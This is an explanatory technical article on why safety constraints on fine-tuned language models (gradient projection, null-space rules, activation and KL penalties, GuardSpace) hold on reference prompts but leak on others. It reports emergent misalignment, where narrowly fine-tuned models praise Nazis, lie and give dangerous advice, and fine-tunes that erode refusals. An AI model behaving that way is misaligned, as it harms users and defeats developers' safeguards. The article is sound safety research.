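# Why constraints on fine-tuned networks can hold on training inputs and fail on others

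## What does it mean to constrain a fine-tune?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller and more specific dataset. A company might take a general language model and train it a little longer on medical questions, or on its own code. For each example answer the network assigns a probability to every next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss function measures how far those probabilities fall short, and an optimizer moves the weights a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for its answer, the loss is

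$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The sum includes only the training examples, so the loss doesn't specify how the model should behave on other inputs, but that behaviour often changes too. The Alignment Forum post *Selective Generalization* describes a small Google model, Gemma-2b-it, fine-tuned on greatest-common-divisor problems. The model became sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, although the data contained no examples of this. A disposition like this, which appears across many topics, is called a *trait*. Constraining a fine-tune means adding a rule to training that is intended to let the model learn the task without acquiring the trait.

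Developers have to compute or check a constraint on particular inputs, called its *reference set*. An input is *off-distribution* if it is of a kind found in neither the training data nor the reference set.

### Weights, updates and the residual stream

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. A matrix $W_0$ multiplies a vector $h$ of internal activations to produce $W_0h$. Fine-tuning changes the matrix to $W_0 + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the weight update.

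Many of the experiments on unwanted traits use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update:

$$W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k},\; r \ll \min(d,k).$$

$B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. On GPT-3, where the full rank is as high as 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank $r$ of one or two could be enough.

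Low rank limits how many independent directions the update can use, but not which ones, so it is not a safety constraint in itself. At rank one, the update is $b\,(a\cdot h)$, so the layer adds the fixed vector $b$ to its output in proportion to the component of its input $h$ along $a$. This happens on every prompt whose activations have some component along $a$, whether or not the prompt resembles the training data.

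Layers pass information to each other through the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, performs a computation, and adds the result back. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A change at layer 10 therefore becomes part of the input to every later layer, and a matrix that fine-tuning never touched can still produce new outputs because its inputs have changed.

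### Emergent misalignment

The trait researchers have studied most closely in this setting is *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary Python code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

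Betley's group also fine-tuned models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. The group suggested that the educational request explains the insecure code, so there is no need to assume the assistant is malicious.

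Later studies have found misalignment in the educational control too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and again found almost no misalignment under plain questions. When they added classroom wording like that of the training prompts, 7.1% of answers were misaligned on average (only 0.3% for GPT-4o). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and could not reproduce the contrast between insecure-code and educational models in judged answers. The insecure-code models misbehaved in 1.8 to 5.2% of answers and the educational ones in 4.5 to 8.0%.

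The measured rate of the effect depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a pre-registered set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's group picked the eight afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, so the lower figure is the better guide to how often the trait shows up. The rate also depends on the scoring. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Betley's group divided the number of misaligned answers by the number of coherent ones. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, divide by all answers, which gives lower rates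 for the same behaviour. Rates are safest to compare when they come from the same questions and the same judge.

Insecure code is also a fairly weak trigger in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein tried it on 12, and only two, both above 200 billion parameters, became misaligned on both random seeds. Other data is a stronger trigger. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reports broad misalignment from bad advice on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and from reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to the loss of that training. Small models are susceptible too. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg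 and colleagues, 2025) cites work that induced the effect in models of half a billion parameters with rank-one LoRA in only a few layers.

### From a trait to a direction

Some constraints act on the trait itself, and for that a developer needs to locate it inside the network. The usual method takes a difference of mean activations. Kaczér and colleagues put the same $N$ questions to a model twice, once under a system prompt that tells it to be evil and once under a helpful one. A judge discards the cases in which the prompts failed to bring out the intended behaviour. For each remaining question $q_i$ they average the activations at layer $l$ over the tokens of the response, giving $h^l_+(q_i)$ under the evil prompt and $h^l_-(q_i)$ under the helpful one. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages:

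$$e^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N h^l_+(q_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N h^l_-(q_i).$$

The recipe works for almost any disposition that a prompt can elicit. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to 240 character traits, including "acerbic" and "speculative".

A difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets of responses, including vocabulary and tone. Nadaf tries to control for this by giving the model the same response under two system prompts, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so the difference cannot come from the response's wording. Stacking many such differences and keeping the strongest components gives a small subspace instead of a single direction. Drake and Eberstadt compare the activations on misaligned responses with those on aligned ones. Wang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained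 to represent activations using a few features from a very large dictionary. They looked for features (*SAE latents*) that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, and found one, which they call the "toxic persona", that increased misbehaviour when added and reduced it when subtracted. These procedures may produce different vectors, even when the papers give their results similar names.

Once a direction is known, *projection* can remove it. For a unit vector $v$, the operation $h \leftarrow h - (v\cdot h)\,v$ removes the component of $h$ along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For a subspace with orthonormal basis $V$, the operation is $h \leftarrow (I - VV^\top)h$. The same algebra applies to a gradient or a weight update.

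### Four places to put a constraint

A constraint on fine-tuning can act on the gradient, the weight update, the activations or the output probabilities. The table gives a typical version of each.

| Object | What the rule holds fixed | Inputs | Place in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Loss on safety examples, to first order | A small reference set, sometimes one example | The trained weights |
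| Weight update | A matrix's output on stored activations | Reference prompts run through the original model | Each constrained matrix |
| Activations | Distance from the original model's activations | The training data | Selected layers |
| Outputs | Distance from the original model's token probabilities | The training data | The final output only |

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* gives a gradient constraint in its plainest form.

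 That 2025 paper compares two gradients at each step, $g_{\text{task}}$ from the user's data and $g_{\text{safe}}$ from safety data. A negative inner product means that the task step would raise the safety loss, and in that case the method removes the offending component:

$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}.$$

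A small step of size $\eta$ along the corrected gradient changes the safety loss by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g'_{\text{task}}$, which is zero. The cancellation is exact only to first order, and only for the loss on the examples used to compute $g_{\text{safe}}$. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses just one example, citing evidence that the gradient's main directions overlap by more than 0.8 with those from a full batch. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead trains for safety and protects general abilities, using a subspace of gradients from a small reference set.

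A constraint on the weight update can be stricter. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, run harmful prompts through the original model, which refuses them, and store the activations that enter a given matrix as the columns of $X$. The *null-space constraint* then requires

$$\Delta W X = 0, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad (W_0+\Delta W)X = W_0X.$$

They impose this condition by computing the eigenvectors of $XX^\top$ and keeping those with eigenvalues near zero, which are directions in which the stored activations have almost no component. They then project every update onto the span of those eigenvectors. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, impose the same condition by projecting the gradient, using general reasoning data instead of harmful prompts. They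 note that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so they keep every direction whose eigenvalue is below a small cutoff. The equation therefore holds only approximately, even on the reference set.

An activation constraint leaves the weights free and penalizes movement inside the network. In the version that Kaczér and colleagues test, $z_\theta$ collects the residual-stream vectors at every fifth layer and every token position, and $z_{\theta_0}$ is the same collection from the original model:

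$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert z_\theta - z_{\theta_0}\rVert^2.$$

Peng and colleagues combine their weight rule with a narrower penalty of this kind. It covers only the SAE latents they associate with refusal, and they compute it on a fresh sample of harmful prompts at each training step. Nadaf goes further and projects the estimated subspace out of the residual stream on every forward pass during training.

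Output constraints ignore the interior altogether. The standard one is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which is zero when the two agree:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta,\, p_{\theta_0}).$$

Kaczér and colleagues compute the penalty for departing from the original model on the fine-tuning data itself. With LoRA, the original model is always available because switching off the adapter restores it. The penalty applies equally to all kinds of change, so it can also hinder learning a harmless task that requires new behaviour, as benchmarks of these methods show.

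### Three gaps

Each rule fixes a particular quantity at a particular place in the network, and only on certain inputs. The developer wants the trait to stay absent in every conversation, which is a much broader requirement.

A constraint enforced on reference inputs may not hold on other inputs. The equation $\Delta W X = 0$ means that the update maps any linear combination of the stored activations to zero. But if an activation $h'$ has a component outside their span, $\Delta W h'$ can be large. Penalties on activations or outputs have the same limit. For example, a KL term computed on coding examples doesn't measure how outputs change in a conversation about medicine. Peng and colleagues point out that, with activation penalties, if training leaves the size of $\Delta W$ unbounded, the change on an unseen harmful prompt is also unbounded.

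Another gap separates the constrained weights or layer from the rest of the network. If a matrix's input moves from $h_0$ to $h_0 + \Delta h$, its output changes by

$$\Delta W h_0 + W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,\Delta h.$$

A null-space constraint removes the first term on the reference set. The second term depends on what earlier layers have done, and it remains even if $\Delta W$ is zero. Nadaf reports that projecting a subspace out of the activations during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting the same subspace out of the weight gradient gave 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so each result should be compared with its own baseline. The activation projection also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tune was supposed to teach.

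The last gap is between the estimated direction and whatever produces the trait in a new context. A direction is an average over particular prompts and responses, and a model may produce the same behaviour in other ways. Drake and Eberstadt describe the misaligned persona in Qwen2.5 models as partly shared between fine-tunes, with no single universal axis. When they removed a model's own persona direction, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. Nadaf removed an estimated subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated text, which eliminated about a third of the misalignment. This result does not show whether the rest arose through other mechanisms or the removal was too weak.

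## Why can an update that changes nothing on some inputs change others?

The null-space constraint is the strictest rule described so far because it allows no change on the reference set. It is also the easiest to analyse, because linear algebra is enough to work out its effects for a single weight matrix.

### What the constraint leaves free

If $D$ is the update to one weight matrix and the columns $k_j$ of $K$ are the reference activations, the constraint is $DK=0$. Because multiplication by $D$ is linear, the update also has no effect on any other activation in the span of $K$. The constraint therefore generalizes to any new prompt whose activations at this matrix are linear combinations of the reference activations.

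Any other activation $h$ splits into a part $h_\parallel$ inside the span and a part $h_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The first part drops out, which leaves

$$Dh = Dh_\parallel + Dh_\perp = Dh_\perp .$$

The constraint puts no limit on $Dh_\perp$. Its value depends on whatever the training data rewarded.

A three-dimensional example makes this concrete. Suppose the protected activations are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Their span is the plane of vectors whose third coordinate is zero, so an allowed update has to ignore the first two coordinates. Take the update that reads the third coordinate and adds it to the output:

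$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad D\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0\\0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output for the new activation $(0.8,0,0.6)$ changes by 0.6, even though the activation looks close to the reference set: it has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the protected activation $(1,0,0)$. If training made $D$ ten times larger, the output would change by 6, and a developer checking the two protected activations would still find no change.

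Projecting a proposed update $\tilde D$ gives $\tilde DP$, where $P$ removes any component inside the span of $K$. This constraint can make changes on other inputs larger. Suppose the task requires the output at $(0.8,0,0.6)$ to move by 1. Without the constraint, the smallest update that does this moves the output at $(0,0,1)$ by 0.6. With the constraint, the update can use only the third coordinate, so it must multiply that coordinate by $1/0.6$, and the output at $(0,0,1)$ moves by 1.67.

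*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that projection can also make an edit less effective, because it shrinks the edit when the activation being targeted lies largely in protected directions.

### Why the zero is only approximate

If activations have $d$ coordinates and the reference set contains $d$ linearly independent activations, they span the whole space and the only allowed update is $D=0$. Each prompt supplies one activation per token, so a few hundred prompts may be enough to rule out every other update. A more varied reference set protects more inputs but leaves fewer updates available for learning the task.

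The eigenvalue cutoff described earlier, written $\varepsilon$ here, gets around this. It applies to the matrix $KK^\top$, which has the same null space as $K^\top$ and is much smaller than $K$ when there are many activations. Each of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, with unit eigenvector $u_i$, has a simple meaning:

$$\lambda_i=\sum_j (u_i\cdot k_j)^2,$$

the total squared component of the reference activations along $u_i$. For an update restricted to directions with eigenvalues up to $\varepsilon$, the change on the reference set obeys

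$$\lVert DK\rVert_F^2=\sum_{\lambda_i\le\varepsilon}\lambda_i\lVert Du_i\rVert^2\le\varepsilon\,\lVert D\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The leak is small if the cutoff and the update are both small, but the bound grows with the update.

The eigenvalues also determine what a given reference set protects. Adding near-duplicates of a prompt raises eigenvalues that were already large and protects almost nothing new. If a kind of prompt appears only once, the eigenvalue for its distinctive direction may fall below the cutoff, and the method then allows updates along that direction even though the prompt was in the reference set. An eigenvalue measures how much of the reference activations lies along a direction, which may have little to do with how much that direction matters for safety.

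### From continual learning to knowledge editing

The idea comes from continual learning, which studies how to train one network on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) cites several methods from 2017 onward that constrain each update to reduce interference with previous tasks. A 2021 method, Adam-NSCL, did this using the null space of each layer's inputs. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the projection from this work to knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a language model by altering its weights directly.

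AlphaEdit treats one matrix in a layer's feed-forward block as a memory. The incoming activation, or key, encodes a subject and a relation, such as the latest Olympic Games and where they took place. The output, or value, encodes the answer. Fang and colleagues estimate the keys to protect from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, and treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero. With $K_1$ and $V_1$ for the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_p$ for the keys of facts edited earlier, they minimize

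$$\lVert (W+\tilde DP)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert\tilde DP\rVert^2+\lVert\tilde DPK_p\rVert^2 .$$

These terms fit the new facts, keep the update small and protect earlier edits. The Wikipedia facts don't need their own term because the projection is supposed to preserve them.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B using CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edits, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, the earlier method it modifies. It was less successful at preserving similar facts. On questions that pair the edited relation with a closely related subject, the score fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, so the projection probably helped. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and got 69.0% for AlphaEdit. The algebra would predict the remaining damage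 if a related subject shares some of the unprotected component that the edit acts on. Leakage through the cutoff could also account for part of it.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured that leakage. It notes that $KK^\top$ typically has full rank, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector and the method depends entirely on the cutoff. Over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's total change to the protected activations kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. MEMIT has no projection, but it penalizes changes to the protected activations, a penalty AlphaEdit had dropped as unnecessary. Liu and colleagues restored the penalty alongside the projection and report that their version still works after 10,000 edits. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the estimated null space is also approximate because the protected keys are a finite sample of the knowledge stored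 in the model.

Suresh and Hariharan also tested AlphaEdit beyond the 3,000 edits of the original evaluation. Performance remained stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also weakened the models' refusal behaviour on XSTest, a safety benchmark. The reference set consisted of encyclopedia facts, so nothing in the method was designed to protect refusals.

### GuardSpace and its reference prompts

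*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts refusals into the reference set. Its method, GuardSpace, is LoRA with two additions, one of which changes the adapter's starting point. GuardSpace runs 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection through the model and ranks the components of each weight matrix by how much they contribute to the matrix's output on those prompts. It freezes the components that contribute most and uses the 128 that contribute least as the initial adapter.

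The other addition is the projector $P$, which they compute from the activations $X$ of a further 520 harmful prompts. With $B_0A_0$ for the initial adapter and $BA$ for the adapter during training, each matrix becomes

$$W' + BAP,\qquad W'=W-B_0A_0P .$$

Subtracting the initial adapter leaves the model unchanged at the start of training. On the reference activations $PX=0$, so the adapter contributes nothing whatever values training gives to $A$ and $B$. In practice, $PX=0$ probably holds only approximately here too. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 coordinates at most of its matrices, and 520 prompts of only ten tokens each would already supply 5,200 activation vectors, which could span the whole space.

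In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 900 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 100 harmful examples. They then gave the model malicious prompts and used a classifier to flag unsafe answers. The harmful score, the share of answers flagged, was 4.4% for the original model, 56.0% after ordinary LoRA and 3.6% with GuardSpace. It was 14.4% with AsFT, an earlier method that penalizes updates perpendicular to the weight difference between a base model and its safety-trained version. GuardSpace was also slightly more accurate than AsFT on the mathematics, at 28.0% against 26.0%. The paper's abstract describes 3.6% and 14.4% as averages, but they are the scores for GSM8K alone. Averaged over four fine-tuning tasks, the harmful scores are 2.7% for GuardSpace and 8.1% for AsFT.

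Almost all of the protection comes from the projector. Removing it raises the harmful score to 52.0%, while replacing the special starting point with LoRA's usual one raises it only to 5.2%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a random projector, and the model then complied with nearly all harmful requests at every stage of training. They take this as evidence that the particular null space matters. The control is odd, though, because the model with no projector resisted harmful requests for about seven passes through the data, and one would not normally expect a random restriction on the adapter to do much more harm than no restriction.

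How far the result generalizes depends on the prompts used to build and test the projector. Zhang and colleagues say they built it from RealToxicityPrompts, but their citation and download link are both for a different dataset, SORRY-Bench, so they probably used that instead. The main test used prompts from BeaverTails, so the test and reference sets were separate. Both consist of requests or statements that a safety-trained model should handle cautiously. The table gives harmful scores in percent for the main test and four others, all after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

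| Projector built from | Tested on | Original model | LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench (named as RealToxicityPrompts) | BeaverTails | 4.4 | 56.0 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Same | OR-Bench | 5.0 | 77.1 | 23.7 | 4.1 |
| Same | HEx-PHI | 15.2 | 59.1 | 12.7 | 18.8 |
| Same | ToxiGen | 0.7 | 34.8 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| ToxiGen: gender, race and religion | ToxiGen: disability | 0.6 | 34.4 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

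GuardSpace stays close to the original model throughout, although AsFT has a lower harmful score on HEx-PHI. Small differences are weak evidence, because the original model scores 4.4% on the main test here but 2.4% in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 preprint. That gap is larger than the one between GuardSpace and the original model.

The ToxiGen experiment in the last row is the most direct test of unfamiliar prompts. Zhang and colleagues held out one targeted group and used a separate text-embedding model to check that the two sets of prompts differed in meaning. Their average similarity was 0.26. But the algebra concerns the fine-tuned model's own activations. Even if an embedding model places the topics far apart, hateful text about one group may produce activations that lie largely within the span of those produced by hateful text about other groups. It would be more informative to measure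 the fraction of each held-out activation that lies outside that span.

Increasing the reference set from 120 to 220 prompts lowered the harmful score on the main test from 24.8% to 4.4%, but increasing it to 520 lowered the score only to 3.6%. This fits the idea that once the prompts span most of the directions that harmful requests use, more of the same kind add little. The protection was still not exact on new prompts. On 180 prompts from BeaverTails, GuardSpace moved the model's internal representations by an average distance of 1.74, compared with 9.71 for LoRA.

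These experiments are good evidence that a few hundred harmful requests can protect refusals of other harmful requests. They don't test a trait like emergent misalignment, which appears in answers to ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the model kept its general knowledge after fine-tuning on a sentiment task, scoring 45.8% on the MMLU knowledge test compared with 46.1% originally, so the method doesn't seem to cause wide damage outside its reference set. But a multiple-choice knowledge test might not detect a change in character.

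### When change elsewhere is unavoidable

The algebra shows only that an update may change the outputs on other inputs, but Awasthi and colleagues prove that it must do so under certain conditions. They consider all the weights $\theta$ together instead of a single matrix. For an input $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, evaluated at the original weights $\theta_0$. A small weight change $\Delta$ then changes the output on $x$ by about $J_x\Delta$.

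Stack these matrices for the $m$ fine-tuning examples and call the result $J_S$. With a squared-error loss, each step of gradient descent is a combination of the rows of the current version of this matrix. Early in training, then, the weights move only within the span of the rows of $J_S$, which Awasthi and colleagues call the *fine-tuning tangent space*, $T$. The *tangent-space overlap* $\gamma$ measures how much movement within $T$ affects some other population of inputs:

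$$\gamma^2=\min_{v\in T,\ \lVert v\rVert=1}\ \mathbb{E}_x\lVert J_xv\rVert^2 .$$

In words, take the direction in $T$ that disturbs the other population least, move one unit along it, and average the squared change in the outputs. If even this direction causes a change, every direction available to fine-tuning does. *Spillover* is half the average squared change in the outputs on that population after fine-tuning, with $\hat\theta$ for the final weights. The theorem gives it a lower bound:

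$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert f_{\hat\theta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\ \ge\ c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2 .$$

Here $r$ collects the differences between the model's original outputs and the new targets on the fine-tuning examples, so $\lVert r\rVert$ is the size of the edit that training has to make. The number $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of $J_S$, the most that a unit step in the weights can change the outputs on those examples, and $c$ is a constant. (The paper also includes a scaling factor for the outputs, set to 1 here.)

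For a linear model, $f_\theta(x)=\theta\cdot x$, the proof is short. The derivative with respect to the weights is simply $x$. To fit the new targets, the weight change must satisfy $J_S\Delta=-r$. Since $J_S$ can stretch a vector by at most $\sigma$, this requires $\lVert\Delta\rVert\ge\lVert r\rVert/\sigma$. Gradient descent finds the smallest $\Delta$ that fits, and that solution lies in $T$. By the definition of the overlap, the spillover is then at least $\tfrac12\gamma^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, and substituting the minimum length gives

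$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2 .$$

The earlier example fits this formula. Fine-tuning the linear model on the single input $(0,0,1)$ so that its output rises by 1 moves the weights by $(0,0,1)$. This change has zero overlap with $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, so their outputs stay the same. Its overlap with $(0.8,0,0.6)$ is 0.6, so that input's output changes by 0.6 and the spillover is $\tfrac12(0.6)^2=0.18$.

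In a nonlinear network, the derivatives change as the weights move, so the update can leave the original tangent space, and $J_x\Delta$ only approximates the output change. Awasthi and colleagues show that both errors shrink with the square of the edit size, while the main effect shrinks only in proportion to it. For a small enough edit, the main effect is larger than the errors, and the bound holds with a smaller constant.

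This also explains why keeping the weights close to their original values doesn't solve the problem. In the linear case, gradient descent already finds the smallest weight change that fits the data, so penalizing movement can reduce spillover only by preventing the model from fully learning the task. Unlike a null-space projection, the penalty doesn't alter the directions that the task requires. The projection removes their overlap with the reference set, at least in the linear model, but overlap with any other population can remain.

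How often should one expect overlap? For linear regression on Gaussian inputs, with covariance $\Sigma_1$ for the fine-tuning inputs and $\Sigma_2$ for the others, Awasthi and colleagues show that with high probability

$$\gamma^2\ge\frac13\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1)},$$

provided that the fine-tuning examples are few compared with the effective dimension of the data. The right-hand side is zero only if the two populations vary in entirely separate directions.

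Their experiments used synthetic data and small models, including linear regression and a single-layer attention network. They trained each model on two populations, changed the labels on a few examples from one, fine-tuned on those examples, and measured the resulting change on the other population, or spillover. Each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared from zero to six dimensions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover in the attention model rose from 0.006 with no shared dimensions to 0.149 with all six shared. Penalizing weight movement reduced it substantially, but spillover was still large when the subspaces overlapped heavily.

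In another experiment, they moved the second population farther from the fine-tuning data by increasing its variance, and spillover grew. This is expected for the linear model, because multiplying an input by ten also multiplies the change in its output by ten.

The theorem assumes squared error, whereas language models usually train on log probabilities, so it may not apply to them directly. It also assumes that training stays in the near-linear regime, where the weights move so little that the derivatives barely change. The result is about small fine-tuning sets. The overlap is a minimum over all directions in $T$, so adding examples adds directions and can only lower it. Awasthi and colleagues say the implications weaken as the dataset grows.

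The proof also requires the rows of $J_S$ to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more outputs to fit than weights. A language model has one output per vocabulary entry at every token. If the 6,000 insecure-code examples that produced emergent misalignment had 100 tokens per answer and the vocabulary had 50,000 entries, there would be 30 billion outputs to fit. The Qwen model that Nadaf tested has 14 billion weights, and a LoRA adapter trains far fewer.

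The theorem also bounds only the size of the change. A model could satisfy that bound by becoming slightly more formal on unrelated questions, so the theorem doesn't explain why fine-tuning on insecure code can lead to praise for Nazis in particular. Awasthi and colleagues suggest tangent-space overlap as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment, but say that confirming it would take a more detailed study of real language models.

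## Why does projecting the weights not control activations at other layers?

A constraint on one weight matrix limits what that matrix adds to the residual stream. Later layers process the result with their own weights and can produce a component that no update added directly.

### How a blocked direction comes back

Take a residual stream with two coordinates, and let the trait direction $v$ be the first. A developer projects every weight update so that it can't write along $v$. Fine-tuning can still write along the second coordinate, $u$. Suppose that on some prompt it moves the first layer's output from $(1,0)$ to $(1,2)$. The $v$-coordinate is 1 before and after, so a check at this layer finds no change in the trait. The next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $M$:

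$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

At this layer the $v$-coordinate goes from 1 to 3. $M$ is an ordinary transformer operation that passes the stream through and adds a function of one coordinate to another coordinate. Fine-tuning never changed $M$, so projecting the updates at every layer would not have helped. A pretrained model probably contains many maps like this, because later layers have to compute the trait's component from what earlier layers supply.

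If the first layer's output changes by $\Delta h$, the later $v$-coordinate changes by

$$v^\top M\,\Delta h=(M^\top v)\cdot\Delta h .$$

To protect the later layer, the developer should therefore block $M^\top v$ at the first layer, which is $(1,1)$ here. Removing that component from the change $(0,2)$ leaves $(-1,1)$, which keeps the later layer's $v$-coordinate at 1 but lowers the first layer's from 1 to 0. Keeping the $v$-coordinate fixed at both layers requires blocking both $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which in two dimensions leaves no update.

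A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions and much more room, but no single $M$ describes a later layer. Because the layers are nonlinear, the matrix of derivatives that plays the role of $M$ differs from prompt to prompt, and so does the direction to block. Derivatives also describe only small changes. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,u-1.5)$ and adds the result to $v$. At $u=0$ its derivative is zero, so a first-order calculation predicts no effect. Raising $u$ to 1 leaves $v$ unchanged, but raising it to 2 adds 0.5 to $v$.

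Attention also lets a change at one token bring in content from another. An attention head averages content from earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the current token's activations. Suppose one earlier token supplies 0 along $v$ and another supplies 5, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The head then adds 0.5 along $v$. An update that changes the current token's activations only along $u$ could swap the two weights, and the head would then add 4.5 along $v$, even though neither earlier token had changed.

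One could still look for a worst-case guarantee. If layer $i$ can enlarge the difference between two inputs by at most a factor $c_i$, the change after several layers is at most

$$\lVert\Delta h_{\text{later}}\rVert\le\Big(\prod_i c_i\Big)\lVert\Delta h\rVert .$$

If each layer can stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.5, the bound for thirty layers is a factor of about 190,000, which is too large to rule anything out. The bound assumes that every layer stretches the change as much as it can and that the result points in the direction the next layer stretches most. Dot-product attention has no finite factor unless something limits the size of its inputs, because its scores multiply two activations together. Normalization limits their size, but the resulting factor can still be far larger than any stretching the network does on real text, so in practice researchers have to measure how much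 the activations change.

### Nadaf's test of gradient projection

The most direct measurement comes from Nadaf's July 2026 study of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. Nadaf extracted the persona subspace before any harmful fine-tuning, using 12 pairs of system prompts in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). The subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. For the interventions, Nadaf used up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

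The main fine-tune taught the model to give reckless financial advice. Nadaf then measured broad misalignment on 83 groups of prompts, using a larger Qwen model as judge and the same thresholds as Betley's group.

For the weight-side test, Nadaf trained LoRA adapters only on the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward "down" projection. The columns of $U$ combine the directions from the three layers, at most 12 in all. LoRA's factor $B$ determines where an update writes, so at each step Nadaf filtered its gradient:

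$$\nabla B\;\leftarrow\;(I-UU^\top)\,\nabla B .$$

This filter left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without it. The model also learned the financial task about as well, answering finance questions in the trained manner 82% of the time with the filter and 80% without it.

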